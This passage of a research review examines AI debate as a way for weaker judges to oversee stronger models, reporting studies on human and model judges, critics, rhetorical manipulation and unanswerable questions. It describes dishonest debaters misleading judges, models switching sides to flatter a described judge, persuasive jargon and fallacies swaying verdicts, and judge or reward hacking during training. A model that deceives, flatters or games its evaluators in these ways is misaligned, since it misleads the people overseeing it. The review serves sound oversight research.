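The highest accuracy that human judges reached in the study was 65.3 percent, which beat a simple majority by just two groups. In another experiment, judges discussed the debate for up to ten minutes after reading it. Their accuracy fell from 63.0 to 62.2 percent, while their confidence rose.

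Another experiment tested whether people had learned anything beyond the statement under debate. For example, after reading about the ban on supersonic flights, a judge might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Of 89 judges, 58.4 percent chose correctly, almost the same share as in the main experiment. But the result was not significantly above chance, so it only weakly suggests that the benefit carried over.

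In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues had studied judges' prior beliefs. Their human judges, some with mainstream views and some more sceptical, assessed claims about COVID-19 without access to the scientific sources. According to Carro and colleagues, debate did better than consultancy there too, but people's accuracy started higher and improved less. People had lived through the pandemic and probably held firmer views about it than about supersonic aircraft.

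Both studies leave some doubt about what the judges responded to. Carro and colleagues wrote their statements from sources such as NASA, but no subject experts checked them. They also gave each debater a fixed general line of argument, so the dishonest side sometimes had to deny that a technology existed. A judge who has heard of Concorde can reject such a denial without following the argument. A dishonest debater who could choose its own line might concede that Concorde flew and mislead the judge about the ban.

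### Language models as judges

Carro and colleagues also tested language models as judges, a role that models would probably have to fill in most training debates. They gave their debates to several models, none of which they expected to be as capable as the debaters. The table shows how often some of these models picked the true statement.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | Statistically significant |
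|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | no |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | no |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | yes, a rise |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | yes, a fall |

Before the debates, the models were much more accurate than the human judges, probably because the facts were in their training data. A debate could therefore improve their accuracy only slightly but could reduce it a lot. Gemma-3-4B, a small, publicly available model, would have done much better without seeing the debates.

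The researchers wrote a true or false general belief into the models' instructions to make them start from mistaken beliefs, as many of the people had. Claude Sonnet 4 followed these instructions more closely after a debate. Its accuracy rose from 91 to 93 percent with a true belief and fell from 13 to 8 percent with a false one. Consultancy had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92 to 75 percent with a true belief and raising it from 11 to 21 percent with a false one. This may be because a debate always contains an argument for the belief in the instructions, while a consultant may argue only against it.

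Other models behaved differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy when assigned a false belief rose from 4 to 20 percent, so the debates corrected some of its errors. It is hard to tell from any of these results what the models believed, because they were instructed both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false answer may have given more weight to the first instruction.

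When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate as a panel, a copy that disagreed with the other two changed its answer 26 percent of the time when it was right and 18 percent of the time when it was wrong. In panels of different models with different assigned personalities, correct minorities changed their answers less often. Accuracy in the seven-member panels of this kind was 61 percent before the debate, 58 percent before the discussion and 64 percent after it, a small total gain.

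### When an opponent adds something

To explain mixed results like these, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky et al., 2026) suggests that debate helps when the critic, the system that challenges an answer, is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A critic that knows no more than the judge will sometimes attack correct answers and miss mistakes.

One test varied the size of the judge and the wording of its instructions. The verdicts were scored with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones. Under debate, the score varied by at most 0.014 in either direction. Under consultancy, it depended much more on the judge and the instructions, because there was no opponent to point out errors.

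With the larger judge and simpler instructions, debate led consultancy by 0.073, which Elasky and colleagues consider the cleanest measure of what the critic added at that size. An earlier, larger lead came partly from the judge doing unusually badly under consultancy, which shows how a poor comparison condition can make debate seem more useful than it is. The critic and judge came from the same base model, so the result only weakly supports a theory about differences in skill.

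In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton and colleagues deliberately weakened a judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its visible answer to fewer than fifty words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems by itself. Over the course of training, this judge remained most accurate when one system spoke, a second replied and the first spoke again. It was less accurate when the debate ended after the reply, and least accurate when there was no reply. In preliminary tests, the third speech did not improve the normal judge's verdicts, apparently because they were already good.

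Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap between debaters and judge is neither too small nor too large. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters to gain anything, and the small models too weak to follow them. But the human judges benefited, even though they presumably knew the least about these subjects. This fits the theory if people follow arguments better than small models do, but nobody measured that separately, and without such a measurement almost any result could fit.

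Elasky and colleagues' version is easier to test, because researchers can ask the critic and the judge the same questions separately before holding a debate. Carro and colleagues did not report how accurate their debaters were. They point out that accuracy isn't the only skill a debater needs, since one of the two has to argue against the answer it would otherwise give.

### How rhetoric changes the verdict

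In a study also published in October 2026, Liu and colleagues tried to measure how much a debater's rhetoric can sway human judges. They had language models debate who was guilty in four detective stories with known culprits. One side accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent character whom readers had suspected most. Neither side could invent facts.

Each debate had six turns. The two sides first described the facts, then argued their cases, and then replied to each other. The researchers produced one ordinary debate per story, then rewrote one side's argument and reply in various ways and left the other side's words unchanged.

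| Type of change | What the altered side does | Estimated shift towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | adds a further reason and more detail | 11.1 points |
| Anchoring | keeps returning to one fact from its opening | 9.2 points |
| Jargon | describes ordinary evidence in technical language | 7.2 points |
| Fallacy | relies on a faulty form of reasoning | 7.1 points |

In the jargon version, for instance, a witness who got one time wrong shows "a localized temporal inconsistency rather than a system-wide credibility failure". With two versions for each side, there were 64 altered debates and 4 unaltered ones. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a culprit, earning a 50-cent bonus for the right answer.

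Across all four types, the changes moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the altered side (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers altered the right and wrong sides equally often, so which side was right did not affect this figure. No single type had a statistically significant effect. Only 72 to 76 people read each type of change, so the study can't show that length matters more than jargon, or that either matters by itself.

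The 8.6 points are also not a direct comparison with the ordinary debates.

| Which side the researchers altered | Judges | Chose the side that spoke first |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72 | 70.8% |
| The side that spoke first | 148 | 66.9% |
| The side that spoke second | 149 | 49.7% |

The estimate is half of the 17.2-point difference between the last two rows, which assumes that a change helps both sides about equally. Compared with the ordinary debates, the first speaker did 21 points worse when the second speaker was altered, but no better when the first speaker was altered. The figure for ordinary debates has a margin of error of about ten points, so this difference may be due to chance. If it isn't, the changes helped only the side that spoke last.

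The way the researchers selected the altered debates matters more. Before showing an altered debate to people, they had six language models judge it and compared the verdicts with those on the ordinary version. They kept the altered version only if at least one model's verdict moved towards the altered side and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated another version and tested it the same way.

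Some changes that have no real effect would pass this filter by luck. Suppose three of the six models start on each side, and each has a 10 percent chance of changing its verdict whenever someone rewords a speech. The chance that at least one model moves towards the side whose speech was reworded is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent, and the chance that none moves away is 0.9³, or 73 percent. The chance of both is about 20 percent, so the researchers would find a version that passes after about five attempts on average.

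The wordings had already influenced at least one model. Luck with a model wouldn't help a wording persuade the human judges, so this filter doesn't explain away the 8.6 points. But the estimate applies to wordings that passed the filter, and a debater who simply used more jargon would probably gain less. A debater trained to win would also try many wordings and keep the ones that worked. Its advantage could be larger because it would test them on the judge it was trying to persuade.

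The filter also makes it harder to know what persuaded people. A rewritten speech may contain more jargon and also explain the evidence better, and the filter would select it for either reason. The longer versions included an extra relevant reason by design, and a judge who gives weight to an extra reason isn't making a mistake. Liu and colleagues could have checked for the filter's effect by rewriting speeches in plain language, putting them through the same filter, and showing those to people as well.

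Few judges noticed the changes. About 55 percent of those who read an altered debate reported some bias, but so did 49 percent of those who read an ordinary one. The 88 people who correctly named the altered side chose it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else, but they were no better at finding the culprit. Noticing the rhetoric may have made them less likely to be swayed by it, or they may have already decided against a side and so been quicker to call it biased.

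The judges found the culprit only about 51 percent of the time, whether or not the researchers had altered the debate. This doesn't show that the debates were useless, because nobody judged the stories without a debate, and the innocent suspects were the ones the most readers had mistaken for the culprit. But the debates did not make people reliable, and the most confident judges were right less than half the time. Confidence was a useful guide in Carro and colleagues' study but not here, so a protocol that gives confident judges more votes could do well on one kind of question and fail on another.

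Judges were also right much more often when the culprit's accuser spoke first (63 percent of the time) than second (41 percent). Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker. But the speaking order was the same in every version of a story. The culprit's accuser went first in two stories and second in the other two, so the first two may just have been easier. In one of them, a necklace disappears at a party, and marks in the carpet point to a guest in high heels. Of the people who explained their verdict on that story, those who relied on physical evidence were right 29 times out of 34. The rest, many of whom suspected a colonel because his suit had large pockets, were right 4 times out of 16.

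### Questions with no answer key

Many debates people care about have no answer researchers can look up. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied such debates, mostly about moral dilemmas. They couldn't measure whether the judge was right, so they asked whether a model argues more persuasively for a position it also states as its own.

Researchers asked four language models 300 questions, five times each, and treated each model's most frequent answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145. The models debated each other on these, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. The researchers reported win rates, the share of debates in which the judge picked a given debater's side, and used them to calculate ratings like those of chess players.

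All four models earned higher ratings when they argued for their stated beliefs. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. On this view, whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, so a debater can lie even when no answer is known to be true.

A simpler explanation is that the judge already agreed with the debaters. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side of a question about 85 percent of the time, regardless of which models were debating or who defended which side. Language models learn from similar texts and may give similar answers to moral questions. If the judge favours an answer that most debaters also hold, those debaters will win more often when they defend it, even if they argue both sides equally well. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need judges who start out disagreeing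 with the debaters.

Another result fits this explanation better than the researchers' own. They gave a different model, GPT-5-chat, two arguments at a time by the same debater, one for its stated belief and one against it. GPT-5-chat generally rated the arguments against the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant, and found more evidence in them. So debaters won more often when defending their stated beliefs, even though their arguments for those beliefs were worse by these standards. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and therefore produces more elaborate arguments, as it sometimes does in people, but acknowledge that this may not apply to AI systems.

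The order of speaking mattered here too. When the second debater could read the first one's speech before replying, the judge favoured the second debater in five of the six pairings of models. Researchers would need an answer key to find out whether this made the verdicts worse, because the second debater may have won by giving better replies.

The models also adapted to their audience. Before some debates, the researchers described a judge whose views conflicted with the model's stated belief and let the model choose a side. It often switched to the side the judge would like, which it rarely did without a description. Researchers can measure how much accuracy a debater loses by flattering the judge this way on a factual question, but on a moral question they can see only a higher win rate.

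A protocol that works on checkable questions may also be of some help with disputed ones, because many disputed questions contain factual ones. A judge who is good at facts would notice that the gain in Ana's study faded. But two judges who gave the issues different weights could get every fact right, and score identically on a test with known answers, and still name different winners.

Checkable questions may also be easier to judge, and researchers can't avoid this. They can write an answer key only when the evidence clearly favors one side, which gives the honest debater better material. On an open question, both sides may have good studies, and the wrong side may have more of them. Khan and colleagues' honest debaters could find the decisive passage in the text, but a debate about preschool may have no evidence that settles it.

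Finally, the debaters in these tests were not trying to find the judge's weak points. Carro and colleagues didn't train the models to win, and assigned them the statements they defended. Their accuracy figures therefore don't include the effect of judge hacking. Researchers with an answer key can notice when judge hacking starts, because the win rate rises and accuracy doesn't. Disputed questions have no answer key, so researchers would see only the rising win rate.

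Researchers could make test questions more like disputed ones by choosing questions whose answers will become known later. For example, judges could read a debate about whether a new preschool programme will raise test scores at age ten, and researchers could score their verdicts when the results arrive. Nobody would know the answer during the debate, so neither side could quote it. The children's scores would show which judges had predicted correctly, but the judges could still disagree about whether the programme was worth the money.
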